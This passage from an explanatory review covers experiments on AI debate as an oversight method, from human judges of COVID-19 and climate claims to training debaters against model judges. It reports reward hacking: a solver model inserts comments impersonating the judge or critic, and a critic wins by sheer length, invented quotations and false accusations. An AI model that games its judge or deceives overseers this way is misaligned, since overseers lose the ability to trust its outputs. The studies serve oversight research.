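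The study can't measure debate error because there are no agreed answers to compare with. The models' developers had trained them to be honest, among other things, but no one had trained them to win debates, so any handicap in arguing against their beliefs might disappear with practice.

### Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate

People often have strong opinions on public controversies, and a debate between two AI systems may not change them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited as judges 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Over three rounds, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both cited scientific sources, and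 the judges could question them.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points both among people who accepted the consensus and among sceptics. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancies lowered accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% among people who accepted the consensus, but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics. The difference between debate and consultancy among the sceptics was too small to rule out chance.

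Judges were more likely to keep a right answer when the person arguing against it had an opponent. In consultancies, judges who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one kept their answer only 49.3% of the time. In debates, where someone also always argued for the wrong answer, only 12% to 20% of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, depending on how confident they had been. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's result that opposed interests can protect an unsophisticated decision-maker.

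The claims were well suited to debate because each was a single statement that researchers had already checked against published articles, and a debater could support it by citing a few sources. None required the judge to hear hundreds of separate facts, as a large survey would. The debaters also could not choose which answer to defend, so the experiment does not show whether they would have told the truth if they could have won with either answer.

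Rahman and colleagues extended the study to climate change. An early version of their paper describes a test of climate claims with language models as judges. The abstract of the conference version reports that people judged more accurately after debates than after consultancies, by 4% to 10% across the two topics.

GPT-4o also judged the COVID-19 debates while playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. It was right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a role. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found no comparable advantage, as their models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. They suggest the difference may depend on how far an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows.

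### Training debaters to win

In the formal models, debaters have learned to play the game well, but the language models in these experiments were only told to argue and had no training in what persuades the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against copies of themselves on reading-comprehension questions, where the judge saw only the parts of the passage that the debaters chose to reveal. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. More skilful debating therefore helped the judge find the right answer, although the experimenters still assigned each debater an answer to defend.

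In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let one debater choose the answer. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style maths problems, and Bob, the same model in another role, criticised the solutions. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, cast eight votes on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so their payoffs were opposed, as in the formal models.

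When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Training with Bob raised her peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and her accuracy stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, but that isn't possible for the questions debate is meant for, because nobody has the answers.

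This success depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues then penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and each limit kept the game balanced. They think players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in some way. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

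The need for a word limit casts doubt on feature debate's assumption that irrelevant disclosures don't sway the judge. A judge who is swayed by length can be worse off with a longer debate. But a short limit prevents Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, so the designer has to balance the two problems.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob now won by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice was given a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals made no difference with the stronger judge, matching the results for critics who may agree. The threat of exposure that keeps debaters honest in the formal models therefore seems to work only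 if the opponent can reply, at least when the judge is too weak to spot a lie alone.

To check whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither was clearly improving, and they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues had feared. This is some evidence of an approximate equilibrium, but the test covers only strategies that training had already found, so it would miss a misleading strategy that neither player had tried.

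Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, approximated training with a rough form of backward induction. At each step, their debaters generated several candidate speeches and chose among them, taking into account the opponent's best replies. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but optimising the critic's speeches added little. But generating a few candidates is far from optimal play, and a trained critic might find better objections.

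Unlike the debaters in feature debate, the trained debaters didn't know everything. Alice was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems, and we can't tell from her accuracy alone how often she was mistaken and how often she knew a better answer but expected a false one to win. Bob had to argue that she was wrong even when she was right, so the experiment didn't test whether two debaters who could choose their own answers would both settle on the truth.

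In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too noisy, for Bob to learn what would persuade it.
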